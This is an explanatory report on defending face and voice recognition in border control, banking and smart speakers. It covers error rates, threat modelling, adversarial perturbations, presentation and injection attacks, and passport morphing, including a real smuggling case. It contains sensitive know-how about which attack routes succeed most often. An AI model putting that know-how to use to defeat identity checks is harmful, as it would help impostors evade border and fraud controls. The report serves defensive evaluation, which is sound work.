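# Securing face and voice recognition against deliberate attack, in border control, authentication, surveillance and voice-controlled devices

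## How face and voice recognition work, and why accuracy is not security

Face and voice recognition systems work out who a person is, or what a person has said, from an image or a sound recording. Border agencies use face recognition at automated gates, where the traveller's face must match the photograph in the passport. Banks and phone makers use faces, and sometimes voices, to let customers into accounts and devices. Police forces use cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and household devices take spoken commands. In all these places a computer makes or prepares a decision that a guard, a clerk or a telephone agent used to make, and some people would benefit if that decision were wrong.

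"Voice recognition" covers two tasks. Speaker recognition works out who is talking, while speech recognition turns the sound into words. A bank that checks a caller's voice uses speaker recognition. A smart speaker that unlocks a door on command uses speech recognition, and sometimes speaker recognition too.

### From the sensor to the decision

Before a system can recognise someone, it needs a reference sample from them, and giving one is called enrolment. At a border gate the reference is the passport photograph; for a bank it may be a selfie or a recorded sentence. Busch's review, *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, distinguishes two uses of the reference. In verification (1:1), the user claims an identity, and the system compares a new sample with the reference for that identity. In identification (1:N), nobody needs to claim an identity, because the system compares the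 sample with the references of all N people on a list and picks the most similar one, if it is similar enough.

A face recognition system first takes a picture with a camera. Software then finds the face, turns it upright and reduces it to a small image of fixed size, often 112 by 112 pixels. A voice recognition system starts with a microphone, which records the air pressure thousands of times a second.

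The system then checks image quality, because a blurred or badly lit face gives an unreliable comparison. Busch describes an international standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, for rating face images from 0 to 100, where a low rating predicts a low similarity score when the image is compared. The standard also covers feedback that people can act on, such as a wrong head angle. These checks measure how useful an image is for matching, so a sharp, evenly lit print of somebody else's face can score well.

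The liveness check, or presentation attack detection (PAD), tests whether a living person is in front of the sensor. It looks for signs of a photograph, screen or mask, or of a loudspeaker in the case of voices. Some systems run it before matching and others run it alongside. Busch thinks too few face systems have one.

A neural network then turns the face into an embedding, also called a template, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs of many people until pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. No single number stands for the nose or the distance between the eyes. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this component an "identity extractor". Speaker recognition uses the same idea, with a network trained on recordings of many speakers.

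The system compares two embeddings, a and b, by calculating a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (length of a × length of b)

Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two unrelated lists score near 0. A score at or above a threshold the operator chose beforehand counts as a match. The gate opens if there is a match; otherwise, the traveller goes to an officer. Where there is a liveness check, the person normally has to pass that as well.

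Busch reproduces a diagram from the international standard on presentation attacks that marks almost every stage, and the links between them, as a possible target. An attacker can hold a false object up to the sensor, swap the sample on its way to the model, replace the reference in the database, or change the score or the decision.

Speech recognition also starts with a capture step, but its model then maps the sound to a likely string of words without using a reference or an identity threshold. Unless the maker adds speaker recognition, anyone within range of the microphone can give the device a command.

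### What the error rates count

A matcher can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people, none of them trying to deceive, that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own reference that the system wrongly rejects. Both depend on the threshold T:

FMR(T) = share of different-person comparisons that score T or more

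FNMR(T) = share of same-person comparisons that score less than T

Raising T lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. A vendor can therefore make either rate look good by letting the other get worse, so an FNMR means little unless the FMR is reported with it.

NIST deals with this by fixing the FMR and comparing the FNMR. Its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) runs developers' algorithms on large collections of images that the developers do not get to see. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications* lists the leading results across the October and November updates:

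| Images compared | FMR fixed at | Lowest FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% |
| Visa photograph with border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% |
| Border photograph with border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% |
| Self-service kiosk photograph with border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.72% |

Largely the same developers lead in every row, so most of the difference comes from the pictures. At a kiosk, travellers may not face the camera directly, and the light varies. If 100,000 honest travellers used the system each day, the best algorithm would reject about 140 under visa-to-border conditions and about 3,720 at the kiosks.

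The leading error rates are less settled than two decimal places suggest. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) put the lowest rates in the September 1 update at 0.16% for border-to-border comparisons and 0.53% for kiosks, and the outlet has not explained the difference. The leaders' results are also a poor guide to the rest of the field. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the algorithm ranked 112th of more than 350 on border photographs had an FNMR of 1.08%, nearly four times the 0.28% in the table.

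At a single threshold, the FMR for a particular group can also be much higher than the average. Biometric Update reported that in the September results, West African subjects were the regional group with the greatest disparity for 97.3% of the algorithms, and women were the sex with the greater disparity for 98.8%.

False matches are more likely in identification than in verification because, as NIST explains, when the person in front of the camera is not on the list, the algorithm has to give low scores to all N people who are. Suppose that the FMR is 1 in 10,000 and that the comparisons are independent. A search of a list of 1,000 people then has a probability of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of producing at least one false match. At an FMR of one in a million, the probability is about 0.1% for the same list and 63% for a list of a million people. A search can also fail to return a person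 who is on the list, and the rate of this error is called the false negative identification rate, or miss rate.

### People and machines on the same faces

Developers and journalists sometimes call these systems superhuman, which here means only that they make fewer errors than people do on ordinary samples. A superhuman speech system would get fewer words wrong than human listeners do from the same recordings. For faces, there is a good deal of evidence for the claim, partly because people are bad at the task. Almost everyone recognises friends and family easily, but the job at a border is to match two pictures of a stranger, which is much harder.

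White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. Students came to their desks with numbered cards. When an officer typed in the number, a photograph of either that student or another one appeared for ten seconds, and the officer had to say whether it was valid. The students did not know which kind they were presenting. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Years of service made no measurable difference. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test that uses pairs of photographs, the officers did about as well as the general population, averaging 79.2% correct against 81.3%. Robertson (2018), in *Face Recognition*, gives error rates of 15 to 20% as standard on that test.

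The conditions in Sydney made the officers' task easier. The photographs were only days old, and the experimenters had to pick each false one from a group of just 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real fraudster can look for a closer double. The students also made no attempt to change their appearance, so the 14% is closer to a human false match rate, with some selection for likeness, than to a measure of how well officers cope with disguise.

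The best-known direct comparison of people and face recognition algorithms is now mainly of historical interest. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave the same test to several groups of people and to four neural networks from 2015 to 2017. The groups included forensic examiners, who compare faces for the courts, and super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural gift for recognising faces. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), by David White, one of the researchers, gives the rough scores. Students had error rates above 30%, and the professional groups had error rates below 10%. Three of the twelve super-recognisers and nine of the 87 professionals got the maximum score. Each network did better than the one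 before, and Phillips and colleagues found that the newest scored above the median forensic examiner. Averaging one examiner's judgement with the best network's gave a perfect result.

That perfect result came from only twenty "human-difficult pairs", according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), which later reused the material. A method that is wrong on one pair in ten would still get all twenty right about one time in eight. The test could show that the machines had caught up with skilled people, but it was far too small to measure the rare errors that matter at a threshold of one in a million, and its pairs were hard for humans in particular.

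Later systems have done better still. *Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (2023) used another difficult set of pairs and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher score than a different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The median for both groups of human participants was 0.604, while two commercial systems that NIST had tested scored 1.0. The images were all frontal, which favours the machines. People can match the machines on easy pictures. In *Masked Face Recognition* (2021), the human experts and the two better systems made no errors on unmasked faces, while the two weaker systems had error rates of 2 to 3%.

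So on cooperative, front-facing photographs, the best matching software is at least as good as experts and far better than the average officer. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve the result. A face search usually returns a list of candidates, and a person has to decide which, if any, is the right one. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students, with errors on about half the lists. Selecting people for ability seems to help more than experience. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students got 46% right on a similar task, forensic examiners 69% and seven super-recognisers 76%. Human review is also unreliable against deliberate fraud. Busch reports that even trained experts rarely detect more than 60% of passport photographs that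 blend two faces.

None of these comparisons tested the systems against an attacker. Nobody in the photographs was posing as someone else, and nobody had altered an image to fool a particular model. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* separates tests of identity, under FRTE, from tests of image analysis, under FATE. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) lists 1:1 verification, 1:N search, morph detection and PAD as separate benchmarks. A high ranking in verification or search therefore gives a buyer no result for morph detection or PAD.

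### How many tiny changes add up

An adversarial input is an image, object or sound designed to make a model misread it. The most puzzling examples are pictures that look unchanged to a person but get a very different score, an effect that simple arithmetic explains in large part.

Take the plainest possible scoring rule, a linear one. It multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

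score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so an image of 112 × 112 pixels has n = 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Each value runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, as in an ordinary image file. Suppose the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average absolute value of 0.01, and an attacker can change each image value by two steps (2/255, or about 0.0078), which a person would hardly notice.

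To push the score up, the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight and lowers every value that has a negative one. All the changes then pull in the same direction, and the score rises by

37,632 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 2.95

Now make changes of the same size but choose their signs at random, roughly as noise in a camera might. About half of them push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. What is left over typically grows only with the square root of n:

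√37,632 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.015

(This assumes every weight is exactly 0.01 in size. With uneven weights the figure is somewhat higher.) Both altered images differ from the original by two steps in every value, but one moves the score 194 times as far as the other. This factor is √n, so the problem is worse for larger images, and doubling an image's width and height doubles the factor.

Sound has the same weakness. One second of speech recorded as 16,000 samples gives a factor of about 126. An attacker can push the score up to impersonate someone, or reverse every sign to push it down and avoid recognition.

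The figure of 2.95 is only an illustration, because a real face matcher is not linear and a cosine score cannot exceed 1. For small enough changes, however, a network's score is roughly linear, and its slopes, meaning how fast the score changes with each input value, take the place of the weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate the slopes directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the system's answers, or a similar model, and must estimate them. Some of the estimated signs will be wrong, so some of the changes will cancel. But if 60% of the signs are right, the score in the linear example still moves by a fifth of the maximum, about 0.59, which is nearly 40 times the typical effect of random noise.

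An accuracy test will almost never reveal this weakness, because even in millions of honest photographs, noise practically never lines up with the weights by accident. In the example above, even a shift of 0.15, a twentieth of what the attacker achieves, lies about ten standard deviations from the average of random changes. A matcher can therefore have an FMR of one in a million and still fail when an attacker makes small changes in the right direction.

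### Two limits that differ by a factor of 700

A photograph held up to the camera needs no such calculation. The matcher may even be working perfectly, since the picture does show the victim's face and its embedding should come out close to the victim's reference. To measure this kind of attack, testers use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR): the share of impersonation attempts with an artefact, such as a photograph, mask or recording, that the whole system accepts. In a system that requires both a live person and a match, it breaks down as follows:

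IAPAR = (share of artefacts that pass the liveness check) × (share of those that also match)

A better matcher can make the system less secure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of printed photographs pass the liveness check and a mediocre matcher accepts 60% of those. The IAPAR is 0.06. If a new matcher handles poor images better and accepts 95% of the photographs that pass the liveness check, the IAPAR rises to 0.095, even though the FNMR for honest users would probably fall.

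NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US digital identity guideline SP 800-63B-4, sets a limit for each rate. The FMR must be 1 in 10,000 or better for all demographic groups. NIST specifies that this limit concerns "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face against someone else's reference. Testing should also show an IAPAR of less than 0.07. At these limits, 10,000 attempts of each kind would let in one zero-effort impostor and 700 impostors with artefacts.

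The two numbers are compatible because they measure different risks. The FMR is the chance that a stranger happens to resemble the victim closely enough to be accepted, and the IAPAR is the chance that a copy of the victim is accepted. The guideline requires systems to meet the FMR limit and requires face systems to have PAD, but it only recommends the IAPAR limit.

Which rate matters more in practice depends on how many impostors use an artefact. If a system exactly at both limits faces 10,000 impostor attempts, and only 100 of them involve an artefact, the 9,900 zero-effort attempts yield about one false acceptance and the 100 artefact attempts yield seven. Artefacts cause most of the false acceptances once more than about one attempt in 700 uses one. Repeated tries also raise the risk. If five tries with an artefact were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1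 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, against 0.05% for five zero-effort tries. Real tries are not fully independent, since a mask that failed once will often fail again for the same reason.

An IAPAR depends on the artefacts used in the test, so a laboratory that tried only paper prints and phone screens has learned little about silicone masks. Neither rate counts injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false data directly into the system.

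## Deciding which attacks a deployment must withstand

No operator can test a recognition system against every possible attack. The first task is therefore to write a threat model, a short account of who might attack the system, what they would want and where they could act. The threat model determines which tests the operator pays for, and any attack it leaves out will probably go untested.

### Nine points of attack

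The usual starting point is the diagram of attack points that Busch reproduces. It comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016), a standard better known by its number, 30107-1. Busch's version has nine arrows, which fall into five groups:

| Part of the system | Attacks in the diagram | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Presentation attack | Shows the camera a photograph or mask, or plays a recording to the microphone |
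| Data path | Modification of the sample, probe, reference or score | Changes data between two components: the captured image, the embedding made from it, the stored reference on its way to the comparison, or the similarity score |
| Processing | Override of the signal processor or comparator | Takes over the software that makes or compares embeddings |
| Stored references | Modification of the database | Adds or replaces a reference |
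| Decision | Override of the decision module | Turns a rejection into an acceptance |

The 30107 series deals only with the first row. It assumes that the sensor works properly, and excludes tampering with the sensor and protection of the links behind it. A vendor that passes a 30107 test has evidence about one of the nine arrows. A proposed companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, would cover injection attacks and leave presentation attacks to 30107, so a buyer worried about both needs two sets of tests. Adversarial inputs can arrive by either route, as a pattern worn in front of the camera or as an altered file injected behind it.

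Most attacks behind the sensor require access that a traveller or caller doesn't have, but an employee or supplier might. The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) notes that insiders as well as outsiders can subvert a system at any point.

The diagram is also easy to misread on enrolment. If a passport office accepts a morph (a photograph blended from two or more faces), the office itself stores a bad reference without anyone breaking into the database, and everything afterwards works as designed. The second edition explicitly excludes morphs. A threat model should therefore treat enrolment as a separate process with its own points of attack, even when another organisation runs it.

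### What the attacker wants and can do

ISO/IEC divides attackers at the sensor into impostors, who want the system to recognise them as somebody else, and concealers, who want it not to recognise them at all. Some impostors need to pass as a particular person, while others only need to pass as someone enrolled in the system, which can be much easier. With a list of 300 expected passengers and an FMR of 1 in 10,000, an undisguised impostor has a 0.01% chance of passing as one named passenger, but about a 3% chance (300 × 0.01%) of passing as somebody on the list.

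A concealer's success depends on what happens after a failed match. A passport gate sends the traveller to an officer, but a watchlist camera raises no alert, which is the outcome the concealer wants.

A threat model needs to include two further goals. Attackers may want to enrol a false identity, for example to open a bank account in the name of a person who doesn't exist. They may also want to block other people, for example by failing a customer's voice check until the bank locks the account. Blocking can also be a step towards impersonation. The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), the US rule on face matching at borders, provides for manual boarding after a technical failure and a manual document check for a traveller who fails to match. An impostor who cannot fool the matcher may therefore prefer to be checked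 by a person, since the passport officers in the Sydney experiment accepted 14% of the wrong photographs.

According to Busch, the success of a presentation attack depends partly on the attacker's knowledge and window of opportunity. Knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box, and operators can only partly influence it. Anyone can buy a home speaker and practise on it in private. A border agency's matcher is harder to obtain, but a similar commercial product may be a good enough substitute. Operators do control the feedback an attacker receives. If the screen shows a similarity score, the attacker learns whether each change helped, whereas "please see an officer" reveals much less. The attacker also needs material about the victim, such as photographs or recordings, which for many people are online.

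Supervision helps against crude artefacts, since an officer can notice the edge of a mask or ask someone to take off a hat. ISO/IEC cites the risk of deception at the sensor as a reason organisations have made limited use of biometrics in unsupervised settings, particularly over untrusted networks. But an officer watching the traveller cannot see that the image on the screen came from somewhere other than the camera.

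Limits on tries are easy to overestimate. With a limit of five tries per account, an attacker who has the details of 1,000 customers gets 5,000 tries. The limit therefore has to apply to devices, networks and patterns of behaviour as well as to accounts. The risk also depends on whether a successful attack can be repeated. A mask of one person works against that person's account, and somebody has to turn up wearing it, while software that defeats a phone app may work against every customer who uses the app.

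Applied to six kinds of deployment, these questions get very different answers. The entries below are judgements about typical set-ups, and an operator should replace them with the facts of its own:

| Deployment | Likely goals | What the attacker can learn about the model | Who is watching | Tries | Repeatable at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed border desk | Pass as a passport's holder | Very little | An officer, face to face | One or two, with a risk of arrest | Hardly, except with a morphed passport, which works again at other desks |
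| Unattended gate | Pass as a passport's holder; avoid a watchlist | Whether the gate opened | Perhaps an attendant at a distance | A few per journey | Slowly, since a person must travel each time |
| Remote onboarding by phone | Enrol a false or stolen identity | A lot, because the attacker holds the phone and the app | Often nobody | Many, spread over identities and devices | Yes, with software |
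| Watchlist camera | Avoid recognition; cause false alerts | Little directly, though a similar model may be available | Staff who see alerts but not misses | One each time the person passes | Yes, if others can copy a disguise |
| Bank's telephone line | Pass as a customer; lock a customer out | Whether the caller got through | An agent, or nobody on an automated line | A few per account, over many accounts | Yes, with cloned voices and automated calls |
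| Home speaker | Give commands; pass as the owner | A lot, because anyone can buy the device | Residents, if they are at home | Many, for anyone whose sound reaches the microphone | Yes, if a broadcast or online video carries the sound |

When a disguise works against a watchlist camera, there is no complaint, no stolen money and no record, so the operator cannot estimate the number of successful attacks from experience, as the other deployments mostly can. The operator has to send its own people past the camera in disguise and count how many of them it misses.

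### Ranking the threats

A simple way to rank attacks is by the number of successes to expect:

expected successes = number of tries × success rate

In an invented example, an identity service faces two kinds of attack over one year. Attackers try a mask 10 times and succeed in 20% of tries, or twice. They try injected video 10,000 times and succeed in only 1% of tries, or 100 times.

mask: 10 × 0.20 = 2

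injected video: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

For this service, the injected video produces fifty times as many false acceptances as the mask, although a laboratory that reported only success rates would make the mask look twenty times as dangerous. Halving the mask's success rate would prevent one false acceptance a year, while stopping nine in ten injection attempts before they reached the matcher would prevent 90.

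The mask would rank first again if one mask success did more than fifty times as much damage as one injection success, as it might if the mask gets someone into a secure building and the injected video opens an empty account. If even one success would be a disaster, the probability of at least one success is a better measure than the expected number. For the mask, that probability is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, if the tries are independent, so two expected successes are no reason to ignore it.

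The number of tries is usually the least reliable figure, because it depends on what criminals decide to do, and they move to whichever route is cheapest. An operator should repeat the calculation with ten times as many tries and see whether the ranking changes. Low success rates are also hard to measure. If the true rate is 1%, a laboratory that makes 300 independent attempts has a 5% chance of seeing no successes. In the example, a laboratory that sees none in 300 attempts therefore cannot quite rule out 100 successes a year.

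### Border systems in 2026

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) records non-EU nationals who come for short stays. It started on 12 October 2025 and has been fully deployed in 29 countries since 10 April 2026, according to eu-LISA (2026), the agency that runs it. It replaces passport stamps with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints (Wahl, 2026). By the time of full deployment, it had registered more than 52 million entries and exits (The Brussels Times, 2026).

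The published figures are weak evidence about attacks. eu-LISA counted 8,180 refusals of entry up to the end of 2025, of which 77 were for false travel documents and 27 for false visas or residence permits. Many crossing points had not yet joined the system, and countries could run it without biometrics for the first 60 days. Even complete figures would include only the people officers caught.

The EES does make one kind of fraud harder, because countries enrol travellers at the border and an applicant cannot post in a photograph. Busch expects quality checks there to keep poor images out of the database. But if an impostor gets through the first visit with someone else's passport, the record will hold the impostor's own face and fingerprints, and later checks against it should match.

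In the United States, a rule in force since 26 December 2025 allows the authorities to photograph all non-citizens on entry and exit. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) matches the pictures in a cloud service. According to the Department of Homeland Security, CBP uses passenger lists for flights and ships to assemble a gallery of expected travellers from images such as passport photos, visa photos and earlier border pictures. There is no passenger list for pedestrians, so the system compares them one-to-one with their documents where possible. At entry, CBP owns the cameras and an officer decides whether to admit the traveller. CBP usually has no permanent staff at airport departure gates, where an airline or airport may supply both the camera and the boarding staff.

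Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11* (2026) reports that CBP matches faces at all US airports with international arrivals, but at only 66 airports for departures. CBP claims an accuracy above 98%. The department's rule uses the same figure for how often the system matches travellers. That rate measures convenience for honest travellers and does not provide an IAPAR. At land borders, only 113 of the 165 ports use the face system for arrivals, and vehicles carrying several people remain the main difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system* (2026).

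*DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) describes a spring trial of cameras that capture the faces of people leaving on foot without making them stop, held at the Progreso International Bridge in Texas. The department invited six companies to a test site in Maryland and chose three systems, two from NEC and one from Paravision and AiFi. It built a replica of the crossing there before moving to the bridge. The software tracked people as they walked and picked out images good enough for matching, by day and after dark, despite hats, sunglasses and umbrellas. CBP's biometrics director said that image capture had exceeded expectations. The trial is useful evidence about ordinary pedestrians, but people who wear a hat and sunglasses to defeat the camera would need a separate test, and staff have less time to notice them if they never stop.

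The UK has more than 290 eGates, according to the government announcement *8 and 9 year olds now eligible to use eGates*. The gates are self-service, but some travellers have to see an officer, and *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* notes that Border Force cannot always explain why. The larger change is that gates are starting to work without a passport. Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates* reports a three-week trial at Manchester Airport in October 2025, in which gates matched British travellers' faces with government databases. The government's *Guide to faster travel through the UK border* now lists contactless travel for eligible passengers at participating airports, and *Border and immigration systems* describes a government plan to extend facial comparison to more ports from late 2026.

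At an ordinary eGate, an impostor needs both a suitable passport and a face that matches it. A contactless gate removes the need for a passport at the point of crossing. Security then depends more on the stored references, the link to them, and how many records the gate compares each face with.

### How hard is a border to attack?

Border halls are arguably among the harder places to fool a face recognition system. The agency owns the sensor, controls the light and can put officers beside it, and an attacker who fails may be arrested. Checks there do catch simple impersonation. Federal News Network reported that CBP had counted more than 1,600 impostors at ports of entry since 2018, among 223 million travellers processed, or roughly one in 140,000. HSToday's *CBP Introduces Biometric Facial Comparison at Brownsville Port of Entry* gave an earlier count for the southwest border of more than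 250 people using someone else's travel document. Nobody knows how many others got through, and these counts don't show how well the system detects a good mask.

The case is weaker away from the staffed desk. Cameras owned by airlines and airports send images to CBP's matcher over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects an image in transit, but it doesn't stop someone who has tampered with the camera or the computer beside it from sending a false one. The department sets technical requirements for its partners' cameras, but a threat model still has to include the partners' staff, suppliers and maintenance.

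Some border checks no longer take place at the border. Biometric Update's *CBP adds mobile facial verification for departures across the US–Mexico border* describes an app feature that lets eligible visa holders record their own departure. They take a live selfie, and the app checks that they are at least three miles outside the country. Here the attacker may be the genuine visa holder, who wants a record of leaving while staying in the United States. Because the face and the match are both genuine, even a perfect matcher and perfect PAD would offer no protection, and security depends entirely on the location check.

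The reference photograph used in a closely guarded hall can be one accepted years ago by an office that had no camera of its own and perhaps never saw the applicant. Busch writes that passport applicants in the vast majority of countries supply their own printed picture, and that some countries accept uploads for renewals. CBP's galleries can include photographs from passport and visa applications.

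The claim that borders are hard to attack is fair for a mask or photograph at a staffed desk, but much less convincing for the system as a whole. It is unclear how often criminals use other routes, because official figures count refusals and captured impostors but don't separately count injected images or tampered reference photographs. A border agency with a limited testing budget should still check where its reference photographs come from before it buys more masks for testing, because a single bad photograph can keep working at every gate until the passport expires.

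## Keeping blended photographs out of passports

A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces, and it can let both of them travel on one genuine passport. Usually, one of them is an accomplice who is entitled to the passport and submits the morph with an otherwise honest application. If the passport office accepts it, the other person can use the passport too. The passport's paper, printing and chip are all real, so Ngan and Grother (2025) call such a document "fraudulently obtained genuine" in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, a NIST guide for agencies considering morph detection.

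An older version of the fraud used an unaltered photograph of a lookalike. Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detecting morphed passport photos* that a morph includes part of the accomplice's face, so it has a better chance of passing when an official compares it with the photograph on file. They add that a fraudster with stolen identity details could commit the fraud without an accomplice.

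### Why one photograph matches two people

The embedding of a morph lies between the embeddings of the two people in it, and it can be close enough to match both. Suppose the two people's embeddings show no resemblance, with a similarity of 0 and an angle of 90 degrees between them. If the morph's embedding is exactly halfway, it is 45 degrees from each, so its similarity to each is cos 45°, or about 0.71.

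At the gate, the camera takes a new picture, which never reproduces the old one exactly. If new and old pictures of the same person typically score 0.7, and the differences between them have nothing to do with the other person's face, a new picture of either person scores about

0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.49

against the morph. With a threshold of 0.4, the gate opens for both. If the two people look somewhat alike, with a similarity of 0.2, the score rises to about 0.54. These numbers are invented, and a real morph need not lie exactly halfway, but they show why a fraudster gains from finding a partner with a similar face.

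The chip in the passport gives no protection against a morph. When a state issues a passport, it calculates short digests of the photograph and the other data on the chip, and signs the digests with a secret key. The reader at the border recalculates the digests and checks the signature with the state's public key, and the check fails if somebody has swapped the photograph since the passport was issued. But a morph was already in the file when the state signed it, so the check succeeds. The signature proves which state issued the photograph and that nobody has changed it, whatever the photograph shows.

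### From a research paper to a smuggling route

Ngan and Grother trace the first academic description of the attack to "The Magic Passport", a 2014 paper by Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni. In 2018 a member of the German activist collective Peng! tried the attack on a real passport office. According to a NIST presentation, the photograph contained the face of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Busch (2022) reports in *Morphing Attack Detection* that the applicant received an authentic German passport.

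By 2020 criminals were selling the method. Busch cites a report by Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police, who counted more than 40 cases in twelve months at Ljubljana's airport. The service took Albanian citizens through Vienna and Warsaw to Canada. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) reports that they paid between €15,000 and €30,000 and hoped for refugee status. Several passengers on one flight had already passed through e-gates when a Polish border guard noticed something wrong with one of them.

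In a log of conference questions published by NIST (2022), Torkar explained that the group started with its customers and then looked for Slovenian citizens who resembled them. He also said that police read the fingerprints stored in two of the passports and found that they matched the real owner, which helped the prosecution. Comparing those fingerprints with the traveller's at the gate would have stopped the fraud, however good the morph was.

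Ngan and Grother write that the number of other morphs in circulation is unknown and hard to measure without detection technology, and that ordinary border and immigration work revealed the known cases. iMARS, an EU research project on manipulated identity photographs, surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never found a morph and the rest had found between one and five, mostly by eye, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Some agencies had recorded more than a hundred cases of other image manipulation. The low morph counts could mean that morphing is rare or that officers seldom notice it.

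### Measuring how easily a matcher accepts morphs

The usual measure of a matcher's weakness to blended photographs is the Mated Morph Presentation Match Rate (MMPMR). The survey *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection* (2020) explains that this measure is used because the attack succeeds only if everyone in the blend can match the picture.

MMPMR = (morphs that match every person blended into them) / (all morphs tested)

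If 60 of 100 morphs match both people, 30 match only one and 10 match neither, the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR) is 60%. The result depends on the matcher's threshold. *FATE MORPH*, NIST's ongoing evaluation of morph detectors and matchers, sets the threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) uses false match rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A matcher accepts more morphs at these looser thresholds, so a buyer cannot compare the paper's figures directly with NIST's.

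A matcher can lower its MMPMR by rejecting more honest travellers as well. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, an earlier presentation of the same NIST evaluation, gave these examples:

| Matcher, tested in 2022 | MMPMR | FNMR on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose matcher | 39% | 1.2% |
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% |
| Matcher designed to resist morphs | 4.8% | 11.2% |

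The most resistant of the four would turn away about one honest traveller in nine. At a European workshop in 2026, Ngan showed that the error rates of five leading developers' matchers had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. A border agency that buys a newer matcher can therefore expect shorter queues but not much protection against morphs.

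MMPMR also leaves out something that matters to a smuggler, who may try a gate twice or choose between airports with gates from different makers. *Morphing Attack Potential* (2022) proposed a measure that includes both, and the standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025 has since adopted it. Testers compare each morph with several pictures of each person on several matchers. They then fill in a table whose rows give the minimum number of successful attempts and whose columns give the minimum number of matchers. An invented example with three pictures and three matchers might look like this:

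| Both people match in | at least 1 matcher | at least 2 matchers | all 3 matchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 attempt | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| at least 2 attempts | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| all 3 attempts | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Figures can only stay the same or fall towards the right and the bottom. *Arc2Morph* (2026), which uses the measure to compare morphing methods, treats the morphs in the bottom-right corner as the most dangerous because they work reliably on every system. In this example, 10% of the morphs are in that corner. An agency that lets travellers retry should also look at the top row, because a smuggler needs only one success at one gate.

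### Detecting morphs with software

A separate detector can look for morphs. A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, which may be all that a passport office has. It looks for traces of blending, such as odd edges around the iris and nostrils, uneven skin texture or unusual noise. A differential detector also uses a picture known to be genuine, such as a live photograph from the gate. It typically compares the two faces using the same technology as a face matcher, and looks for signs that the passport photograph contains part of somebody else's face.

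Both make two errors, for which NIST now uses the terms in ISO/IEC 20059. *Face Re-morphing* (2026) sets them out as formulas, which in words are:

MACER, or morph miss rate = (morphs classified as genuine) / (all morphs)

BSCER, or false detection rate = (genuine photographs classified as morphs) / (all genuine photographs)

As with FMR and FNMR, one rate means little without the other. NIST's summary table, last updated on 9 January 2026, fixes the false detection rate at 0.003 and compares detectors by the share of morphs they miss. NIST chose this strict limit because nearly every photograph at a border is genuine. *Face Re-morphing* instead fixes the miss rate at 1% and reports the false detection rate, while *Printed and Scanned* reports the equal error rate, the value at which the two rates match. An equal error rate of 5%, which may look respectable in a laboratory, would mean 50,000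 false alarms per million honest travellers at a border.

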